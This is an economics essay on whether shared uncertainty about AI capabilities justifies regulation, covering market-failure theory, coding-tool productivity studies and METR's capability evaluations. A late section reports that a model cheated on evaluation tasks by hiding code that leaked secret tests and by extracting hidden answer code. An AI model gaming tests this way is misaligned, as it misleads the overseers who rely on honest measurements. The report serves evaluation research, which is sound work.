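# Shared uncertainty about AI capabilities and whether it justifies regulation

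## Why ignorance that everyone shares can leave a market efficient

Uncertainty is shared when no party to a decision, including the regulator, knows more than the others about a fact that matters to the decision. Economists also call this symmetric imperfect information. It is common with new technologies, including much of artificial intelligence. The firms that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are often unsure what a system can do when they start selling it. Their customers and the officials who would write the rules may know no more than the firms do.

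Governments regulate many products on the grounds that buyers lack information about them. Economists usually defend such rules by appealing to asymmetric information, where one party knows something relevant that another does not. A label or disclosure duty gives buyers the seller's knowledge, and trade improves. If the seller lacks that knowledge too, there is nothing to disclose, and a case for regulation has to identify another market failure, meaning a specific reason why voluntary trade leaves attainable gains unrealised.

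Writers on AI policy sometimes confuse shared ignorance with information asymmetry. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) starts from the common complaint that regulated firms know far more than the people overseeing them. She then says that the insiders are still learning what their technology can do, and counts this as a further problem of information asymmetry. But this second problem is shared ignorance, at least where the overseers know no more than the insiders. Her main point holds despite the mislabelling. She observes that the EU's AI Act and the US executive order of October 2023 both assumed that developers and deployers have a clear idea of the risks. Where they don't, requiring them to disclose what they know will not reveal much.

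### Used cars, when the owner knows and when nobody does

The economist George Akerlof described the classic case of asymmetric information in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). He imagined used cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so nearly every car should be sold.

Suppose that owners know the quality of their own cars and buyers do not. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.6, owners of cars with a quality above 0.6 also withdraw them, and the average quality falls to 0.3, which is worth 0.45 to a buyer. At every price, the cars on offer are worth only three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars sell.

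Akerlof also worked out what happens when owners know as little as buyers, though this part of the article gets much less attention. An owner who cannot tell a good car from a bad one values it at the average, which is 1, while a buyer values it at 1.5. Any price in between suits both, and if buyers have enough money, every car sells, for a combined gain of 0.5 per car. The market recovers only because the owners know less than before. Some buyers still get a lemon, but owners can no longer pick out the bad cars to sell.

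This model makes ignorance look less harmful than it can be, because it assumes that every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Knowing which cars are bad would therefore not change who should have them. But when a product can hurt people, it would be better if some sales didn't happen.

### A tool that might do harm

In a simple example, a software tool is worth 100 to its buyer and costs 40 to make. There is a 10% chance that it will do the buyer 300 of harm, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will. The expected harm is 30 (10% of 300), so the expected gain from the sale is 100 − 40 − 30 = 30. For now, we assume that neither side minds risk, so each treats a 10% chance of losing 300 as equivalent to a certain loss of 30.

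If the buyer bears any harm, he will pay up to 70 for the tool, and the seller needs at least 40. If the seller has to compensate the buyer for harm, because a warranty or a court would require it, the buyer will pay up to 100 and the seller needs at least 70. They could also split the loss.

| Who bears the 300 | Least the seller will accept | Most the buyer will pay | Gain to share |
|---|---|---|---|
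| Buyer | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Half each | 55 | 85 | 30 |
| Seller | 70 | 100 | 30 |

The price adjusts for who bears the loss. A sale at 55 without a warranty leaves each side 15 better off on average, and so does a sale at 85 with a full warranty. The same people also buy in both cases. Suppose competition pushes the price down to the seller's costs. Without a warranty, a customer would pay 40 and expect 30 of harm, and with one he would pay 70. Either way, a customer who values the tool at 65 stays away and one who values it at 75 buys.

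The gain depends partly on the assumption about risk. Suppose the buyer dislikes risk enough that he would pay 50 to remove that 10% chance. If he bears the loss, the tool is worth 50 to him and the gain shrinks to 10. If a seller who does not mind risk bears it, the gain is still 30. So they both have a reason to write the warranty into the contract themselves, even if neither learns more about the tool.

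### Why regret does not prove that the market failed

The standard for judging such a sale is ex ante (beforehand) efficiency. A situation is efficient ex ante when, given what is known at the time of the decision, no available change would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Judging ex post means looking at how things turned out.

If 1,000 buyers each pay 55 without a warranty, roughly 900 end up 45 ahead. The other 100 lose 255 each, and they would all undo the purchase if they could. They are also the ones who complain to their representatives. Counting buyer and seller together, the sales produce 900 gains of 60 and 100 losses of 240, for a net gain of 30,000 (54,000 less 24,000). A ban would prevent the 24,000 of losses but also the 54,000 of gains. The 900 were no shrewder than the 100, since they all made the same decision on the same information.

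That sum assumes the tools fail independently. Copies of one program may well fail together, in which case there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 sales turn out well and a 10% chance that they all turn out badly. The expected total is still 30,000, but the bad outcome is now a single loss of 240,000. People who don't mind small gambles might reasonably object to one this large.

Evidence of a market failure has to concern the time of the decision. Evidence that the seller knew which tools were faulty would count. So would evidence that the real chance of harm was 25% and that a cheap check would have revealed it, because expected harm would then have been 75 and the average sale would have lost 15. The average sale breaks even at a 20% chance of harm, where the expected harm of 60 equals the difference between value and cost. Buyers and sellers can therefore misjudge the odds considerably and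 still make the right decision. A single spectacular failure is very weak evidence of whether the true chance was 10% or 25%, since one failure is unsurprising either way.

### Contingent markets, and why uncertainty alone breaks nothing

The general version of this result comes from a 1953 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's 1959 book *Theory of Value*. They redefined goods to include the conditions under which they are delivered. An umbrella delivered tomorrow if it rains is one good, and an umbrella delivered tomorrow if it stays dry is another. Economists call these "contingent goods" and call the different ways the world might turn out "states". If people can trade every good for delivery in every state, and all of them take prices as given, the outcome is ex ante efficient.

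Suppose some other arrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded his new bundle at market prices, or he would have bought it already. For a similar reason, everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. The new arrangement therefore costs more in total than the old one. But firms were already choosing the production plans worth the most at those prices, so the economy cannot produce a total worth more, and the supposed improvement is impossible. The same argument applies whether the good is an umbrella or an umbrella delivered only if it rains.

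The tool either does harm or does not, so there are two states. A claim that pays 1 in the harmful state has a fair price of 0.10. The buyer can buy 300 such claims for 30 and stop worrying. That 30 is also the difference between the price ranges in the table.

The theorem does not require people to know which state will occur, or even to agree on the odds, because each person's valuation of a claim already includes their own beliefs. The result is therefore efficient only as judged by those beliefs, which is little reassurance if they are badly wrong. The theorem does require that everyone can verify afterwards which state occurred, and that a market exists for every contingency. No real economy comes close to meeting the second requirement, but the theorem still shows that uncertainty alone does not make a market inefficient.

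### What a regulator who knows no more could do

Arrow himself did not think that real markets met his benchmark. In a 1962 essay on invention, he argued that private firms would do too little research, partly because they had no good way of passing on the risk. Harold Demsetz replied in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that this argument compares an existing institution with an unattainable ideal, which he called the "nirvana" approach. He wanted to compare real markets with real governments, since both pay for information and make mistakes. He named one error in the usual argument "the grass is always greener", meaning the habit of finding a defect in the market and assuming without further inquiry that the state would do better. Another was the "free lunch", which meant overlooking costs. It is not wasteful for a contingent market to be missing if it would cost more to run than it is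 worth.

In the base example, a planner who knew which tools would do harm would allow 900 of the 1,000 sales and stop the other 100, raising the average gain per tool from 30 to 54. Nobody has that knowledge, so it is a mistake to count the difference of 24 per tool as waste by the market. The 24 is the most that a perfect test would be worth per tool, and markets may well buy too little testing.

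Suppose the regulator has the same 10% estimate as everyone else. If she bans the tool, the gain falls from 30 to zero. If she makes the seller liable, the price rises and the gain stays at 30. If she requires paperwork that costs 10 per tool and does not make it any safer, the gain falls to 20. More generally, buyers and sellers trade whenever the expected gain, given the information that exists, is above zero. A regulator with the same information lowers the total expected gain if she forbids some of those trades or forces trades that the parties had turned down. Permitting a trade that nobody wants changes nothing. She cannot block only the bad sales, because she does not know which ones they are.

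This is a narrower conclusion than it may sound. Demsetz's rule applies in both directions, and a fair comparison of real institutions will sometimes come out in favour of the government. A regulator who collects confidential accident reports from twenty firms may end up knowing more than any one of them, and then the argument above no longer describes her position. The efficiency of trade under shared ignorance also depends on these conditions:

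- The parties' beliefs are unbiased, so that dangers they put at 10% come about roughly one time in ten.
- Someone investigates the product as far as is worthwhile, counting the value of the findings to everybody who could use them.
- The harm falls on the buyer or the seller, and none of it on outsiders.
- Whoever bears the loss is able to pay it in full, and can find an insurer for it if he would rather not carry it himself.
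- The parties can reverse the decision once they learn more, or else the person who decides also bears the cost of having decided too soon.

### When some markets are missing

Real economies lack most of Arrow and Debreu's contingent markets. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz asked whether a government could improve on such an economy using only taxes and subsidies. The government in their model cannot see hidden facts or supply the missing insurance, so they avoid the nirvana comparison, at least as far as information goes. A market is "constrained efficient" if even this government could not improve on it. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that markets generally fail this weaker test too, because some combination of taxes and subsidies would nearly always make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

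The effect works through prices, as a variation on the tool example shows. Suppose that part of the 300 of harm is the fee paid to specialists who repair the damage, that the tool tends to fail for many buyers at once, that nobody sells insurance against this, and that the buyers do mind risk. Each additional buyer then adds to the demand for specialists in a bad year and slightly raises their fee for everyone else. With a full set of markets this would not matter, because the specialists would gain what the buyers lost, and people would already have traded claims on the bad year until an extra unit of money in that year was worth the same to both sides. Without insurance, the buyers whose tools fail badly need money just when the specialists have plenty of it, so the higher fee hurts the buyers more than it helps the specialists.

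A small tax on the tool would help. It would deter only the buyers who were barely gaining from the tool, so almost nothing would be lost, while the specialists' lower fee would benefit every buyer in trouble. The government could use the revenue to compensate the specialists.

The theorem seems to justify intervention in almost any market. It applies to umbrellas and haircuts as well as AI systems, so it cannot show that one market needs a regulator more than another. It also doesn't settle whether the right policy is a tax or a subsidy. If the specialists use the tool and repair things more cheaply with it, wider adoption lowers the fee in a bad year, and the government should encourage sales. To choose between them, a government has to know how buyers and specialists respond to prices and how averse each is to risk. When the technology is new, those facts are likely to be as hard to know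 as the technology itself. The model also assumes that the government can set the ideal tax at no cost and without lobbying, so part of Demsetz's complaint still applies.

Greenwald and Stiglitz did rule out arguing from Arrow and Debreu that an actual market, with most of its insurance missing, must be efficient. Both sides have to show whether the market has a particular defect and whether the proposed remedy would help.

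### How the US government treats inadequate information

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires American federal agencies to identify the problem that a new rule addresses, including any failure of private markets. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews the agencies' proposals, explains how to do this in its guidance document, Circular A-4.

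OMB issued Circular A-4 on 17 September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023 with a longer version, which applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025, the White House told the director of OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 text. The White House lists a memorandum dated 12 February 2025 that does so. Joseph Cordes, an economist who had reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, confirmed in February 2026 that the 2003 version was still the guiding document (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

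The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (2010) list the circular's categories of market failure as externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction), market power, and "inadequate or asymmetric information". The word "inadequate" can cover shared ignorance, so an agency does not have to show that anyone is hiding information.

In its passage on information, OMB's *Circular A-4* tells agencies to do more than demonstrate "the possible existence of incomplete or asymmetric information". The circular's 2003 wording appears here as reproduced in a marked-up 2023 draft, where it is mixed with the changes OMB was then proposing. Information costs money to produce and spread, so a market that supplies less than all of it may still be supplying enough. OMB mentions three ways buyers can learn about a product without a regulator: advertising,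 warranties, and information from third parties.

Some of these work better than others when ignorance is shared. Advertising can only pass on what the seller already knows, but a third party can find out something new if somebody pays for the work. A warranty helps even if the seller knows nothing, because the seller takes on the loss for a price, as in the bottom row of the table.

OMB also accepts that people handle information badly, particularly about events that are unlikely but very harmful, and many worries about AI concern such events. Here too, the mere possibility of error is not enough to justify regulation, and an agency that relies on such errors has to document them carefully. Cordes adds that the agency's experts may be no less prone to bias than the people they mean to correct. He wants agencies to report the benefits of correcting such biases separately from those of fixing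 an ordinary market failure.

The return to the 2003 text also restored a warning that OMB had dropped in 2023. Susan Dudley, who once ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, had objected to the deletion, and her paper *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) reproduces the passage with its deletions. The passage begins with the observation that "government actions can be unintentionally harmful". It then sets an especially heavy burden of proof for some kinds of rule, including mandatory quality standards where voluntary standards or disclosure would be enough, and controls on who may enter a line of production, unless those controls are indispensable to protect health and safety. A licence for building frontier AI would presumably have to qualify for that exception.

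The circular guides agencies but does not bind Congress. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an advocacy group sceptical of regulation, argues that legislators working on AI should follow the same principles. In CEI's *Rules for Robots*, the first step is to show that a problem exists, with evidence that it is substantial and usually systemic. Asserting a market failure or citing a handful of bad examples does not meet this standard. The standard is a sound guard against judging a market by buyers' regret, since in the base example 100 out of 1,000 buyers are expected to be unhappy even when nothing has gone wrong.

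The requirement to wait for detailed market evidence is harder to apply to a product that nobody has used yet. That evidence arrives only after people have bought the product, so a regulator who must wait for it will in effect always allow the first sales. In the base example that is the right policy, because the expected gain is 30 and the buyer and seller have agreed to carry the risk between them. If the chance of harm were above 20%, the same policy would lose money on the average sale until somebody noticed.

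## AI coding tools bought before anyone knew whether they helped

An AI coding tool writes or edits program code at a developer's request. Software firms that buy these tools nearly meet the conditions under which a market remains efficient even though neither buyers nor sellers know how well the product works. A firm gets more software for the same wages if the tool speeds up the work, and pays for the lost hours if the tool slows it down. Faulty code may harm the firm's customers, but most of the gain or loss falls on the firm.

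Early buyers and sellers both had to guess how much the tools helped. A seller could report a model's results on test problems, but neither side could tell from those results how much time the model would save a particular team working on its own code.

### Trials, short subscriptions and payment by result

The tool in the base example is worth 100, costs 40 to make and may do 300 of harm. Suppose both sides think the chance of harm is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The sale is worth either 30 or −30, which averages to zero. A trial that reveals the true chance lets the firm buy only if it is 10%, which raises the average to 15 (half of 30). Any trial that costs less than 15 is therefore worth running. If the trial is free to the buyer, the seller is paying for it in the hope of a sale.

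A short subscription serves the same purpose. Suppose the figures describe one month of use, and a month is long enough to find out whether the tool helps. A firm that signs for a year gains 360 if the tool helps and loses 360 if it doesn't. A firm that pays monthly still gains 360 if the tool helps, but otherwise cancels after a month and loses only 30. Its average gain is 165 instead of zero. Economists call this difference option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

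Payment by result leaves part of the risk with the seller. Suppose the buyer pays 70 if the tool does no harm and nothing if it does. At a 10% chance of harm, the seller receives 63 on average and gains 23, while the buyer gains 7. But both sides must be able to verify the result. To verify how much time a coding tool saved, they would need to know how long the task would have taken without it, which nobody observes. A contract could count lines of code or finished changes instead, but the tool can increase those counts without making the software more useful.

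### When a pilot beats waiting

A pilot can also teach a firm how to use AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this motive mathematically. Tewari chose the model's numbers for illustration, and he works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

In his model, a firm can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. Its surplus from using AI is its skill multiplied by the AI's quality. Today's AI has a quality of 1, the firm's skill is 0.8, and full deployment costs 2, which the firm cannot get back. A firm that waits will deploy later only if quality rises above 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's skill to 1.2, which lowers that threshold to about 1.67.

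A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the surplus it is expected to add to the later decision, discounted to the present, exceeds its cost. Uncertainty about the technology is not enough to justify one. A pilot that produces a polished demonstration but no lasting skill is hardly worth paying for.

If the firm expects quality to reach 1.8 on average, Tewari values the pilot at 0.117 and waiting at 0.014. Deploying now is worth −0.098 if the installed system captures a fifth of later improvements, and 0.358 if it captures four fifths. So rapid progress can be a reason to delay, because a system that is hard to update soon becomes outdated, but it is a much weaker reason for a firm that can easily swap one model for another.

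Companies do switch coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose records of the coding tool Cursor begin in February 2025. The company retired Cursor a year later, after most use had moved to Anthropic's Claude Code.

Tewari assumes that the firm knows beforehand how much skill a pilot will add. He notes that a firm may also learn from a real pilot whether the tool is useful, which would make the pilot more valuable. But the firm gains this extra value only if it reads the evidence correctly, and a 2025 experiment gave reason to doubt that it would.

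### METR's randomised trial of 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the experiment between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging about 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

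Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their error was specifically about AI.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for better predictions. The economists expected a 39% time saving and the machine-learning experts 38%, so both groups were less accurate than the developers.

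A firm that had run this as a pilot and asked its staff how it went would have bought the tool. The pilot would have failed in the one respect that matters for the contracts above, because using the tool barely changed anyone's estimate of how much it helped.

Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown depended partly on the developers' deep knowledge of large, old projects and that newer tools might reverse it, so it was not a general finding. METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust takeaway than the claim that AI slows developers down.

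### What researchers found in 2026

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for the returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for the new ones.

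These estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial was missing tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the improvement, though it thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before.

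Self-reported gains are much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three questions about the value of the work rather than its speed gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Value may grow less than speed because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects their estimates were more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected or had different work.

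Company records don't rely on memory. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for approval, and merging it adds the changes to the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

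The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things changed at the company over those months, so He and colleagues compared developers with their co-workers in the same month. They estimated that AI was associated with 1.46 times as many pull requests. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending.

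Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and took about nine months to double. A firm that measured carefully for one month could therefore have cancelled a tool before seeing most of its benefit.

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, it accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, at roughly $60 each. Before the tools, a developer produced about one pull request per working day, so $60 is cheap if the new ones are nearly as useful as the old. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss faults that take longer to surface.

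The gap between writing code and producing something useful is larger still in public data. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimate that adopting three generations of AI tools raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions of the software) by only 30%.

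Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. In their model, AI output is a poor substitute for that work, so even unlimited code would raise final output by a limited amount. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use. The data don't cover software that firms write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where the pattern may differ.

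Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated a much smaller effect. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits, and concluded that AI had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The studies cover different tools, periods and measures, so they do not flatly contradict each other. But a firm that wanted one number for a payment-by-result contract could have found support for almost any. The seller would have earned far more under a contract that paid per commit than under one that paid per release.

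### When buyer and seller make the same mistake

The standard result for shared ignorance assumes that beliefs are right on average. Suppose instead that buyer and seller both put the chance of harm at 10% when it is 30%. Expected harm is then 90, not 30, so a sale that seems to gain 30 loses 30. The contract decides who bears the disappointment:

| Contract | Buyer expects | Buyer gets on average | Seller expects | Seller gets on average |
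|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 55, no warranty | 15 | −45 | 15 | 15 |
| Price 70, due only if no harm occurs | 7 | −39 | 23 | 9 |
| Price 85, full warranty | 15 | 15 | 15 | −45 |

People who make this error also have no motive to look for it. If both sides are sure that the chance is 10%, well below the 20% at which the sale stops being worthwhile, they will see no reason to pay for a test, even though it would save them 30 per tool. Trials therefore protect people who know they are unsure much more than people who are confidently wrong.

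Economists have mostly studied mistakes that only buyers make. The survey *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) starts from a benchmark in which the firm and the consumer are either fully informed or equally uninformed about the harm a product may cause. Consumers subtract the harm they expect from what they will pay, so the firm profits from making the product as safe as is worthwhile even without liability, and liability only adds legal costs.

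This no longer holds when buyers misjudge the danger. Daughety and Reinganum report a 1977 result by the economist Michael Spence that firms in a competitive market without liability will not take the right amount of care if consumers over- or underestimate safety. Firms will take the right amount under strict liability, where the seller pays for harm whether or not he was careless.

Suppose the seller in the example knows that the chance of harm is 30%, and could cut it to 10% by spending 25 more on each tool. That would reduce expected harm by 60 and turn a loss of 30 into a gain of 5. But if buyers believe the chance is 10% either way, they will pay no more than 70 for either version, so the seller doesn't spend the 25. Under strict liability, the unimproved tool costs him 130 (40 plus 90 of expected compensation) and the improved one costs 95. Buyers who know they will get full compensation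 will pay up to 100, so he improves the tool and sells it.

If the seller also believes the chance is 10%, this stops working. He thinks cutting the danger by two thirds would save only 20, less than the 25 it costs. So he sells the unimproved tool even under full liability, and the loss of 30 still occurs.

Even when only buyers are wrong, strict liability is not always best. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, a 1982 working paper published in 1983, Polinsky and Rogerson considered sellers who can raise prices by selling less. If consumers underestimate the harm, strict liability still leads to the right level of safety, but firms sell too little. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care does not pay for the remaining harm. Consumers bear that harm but underestimate it, so they buy more, which partly offsets the firm's restriction of output.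 With enough market power, having no liability at all may even be best, although firms will then take too little care.

Liability can still help a mistaken seller learn. Suppose he thinks each tool has a 10% chance of causing harm, but the real chance is about 30%. If he sells 20 tools with a warranty, he will expect two claims and get about six. If his estimate were right and the tools failed independently, he would get six or more claims only about 1% of the time, so he would soon start to doubt his estimate. Without a warranty, the six buyers might never hear of each other. But buyers will only make claims if they notice the harm. The developers in METR's study mistakenly thought AI had saved them time, so they would have had no reason to make a claim.

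A regulator can improve matters only if her estimate is better than the one buyers and sellers share. In the example, it need not be much better. If she puts the chance at 25% when it is 30%, she is still right to stop the sale, because both figures are above 20%. But she needs some reason to think that her estimate is on the same side of 20% as the true chance. Economists and machine-learning experts, whom she would probably consult about coding tools, made a larger error in 2025 than the developers did. METR's trial would have given her the best available evidence about a particular group of developers, but a rule based on it might have been out of date within a year.

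### Learning from other firms' purchases

Firms may not sort this out for themselves. When one firm tries a tool, others can learn from the result without paying for it, so each may wait for another to go first. Suppose a proper trial costs 25 and its result would be worth 15 to each of ten firms. No firm will run the trial alone, though together they would gain 150. This externality is beneficial, so it supports subsidising trials rather than restricting sales.

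The incentive to wait and learn from other buyers' trials seems to have done little to hold back adoption of coding tools. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily. Sellers also have a reason to pay for trials that would be too expensive for any single buyer, since sellers profit from all the later sales. And much of what one buyer learns does not apply to others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, and individual developers gained more as they used the tools more. Tewari likewise argues that a pilot builds knowledge that is hard to gain by watching others.

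The problem is more serious for measurement. A firm can easily see that a competitor has bought a tool, but not whether the tool helped, so a firm that copies the purchase may copy a mistake. The 2025 trial paid developers about $74,000, at $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, and at that rate a firm with 100 developers would spend more in a month than the trial paid its developers. Any one firm might still leave the experiment to somebody else, and by early 2026 METR was struggling to find developers willing to work without the tools for long enough to run it again.

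## Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, and who knows what about its abilities

A firm trying out a coding tool only needs to know whether the tool helps its own staff, but developers and officials often want to know everything a new model can do. They test this with capability evaluations. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI was preparing to release, and got three very different results.

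### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, a method its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks and then give the same tasks to the model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the success rate falls to 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself may need only minutes, since the horizon does not measure how long it runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

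METR tested Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The shortage of longer tasks makes strong models hard to measure. If a model solves more than half of even the longest tasks, its 50% time horizon lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated. METR had warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

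### How cheating changed the score

Sol often cheated. METR (2026) uses that word when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

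| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves two honestly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester drops those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, so the model's horizon exceeds that task length only if cheating counts as success.

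Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on who is using the result. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. An official worried about hacking might reasonably count stealing a hidden answer as a sign of ability. A model that tries to cheat may also have been able to do the task honestly. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so the result depends partly on the tester's choices.

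METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. People can make a decision despite a lot of uncertainty if every plausible value supports the same choice, but here the plausible values differed by a factor of at least 24, and METR needed other evidence to reach a conclusion.

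### What later tests added

METR has since built a harder set of tasks, and published its update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives second-hand figures, citing The Information, of about one working week for the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, and roughly 3.6 months for the doubling time.

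Models did much worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

OpenAI's records of its own research also give a lower estimate. *Research acceleration* estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the October figure was 35%. So the agents were still failing more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon, when METR's tasks suggested a horizon of about a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. But both sets of results could be accurate, since METR's coding tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, while real research often does not. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra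 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) clearly separated Sol from its successors. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI had supplied AISI with versions that lacked the public models' guardrails against cyberattacks. Even so, AISI thinks the newer models can probably do more than it observed.

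### Unknown, withheld or untested

Uncertainty about what a model can do is shared only if nobody knows, including the developer. A claim that "nobody knows" may be true, but the developer might know and not have told anyone, or anybody who paid for a test might be able to find out. A test may also be able to resolve uncertainty that is shared.

Nobody knows well, for example, how fast AI research at Anthropic is moving. METR's staff spent much of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. METR's *Independent Assessment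 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. They had already seen the data, so more disclosure would not have removed that uncertainty.

The same assessment also involved ordinary asymmetric information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them. Anthropic has a commercial reason, unrelated to hiding danger, for withholding the evidence.

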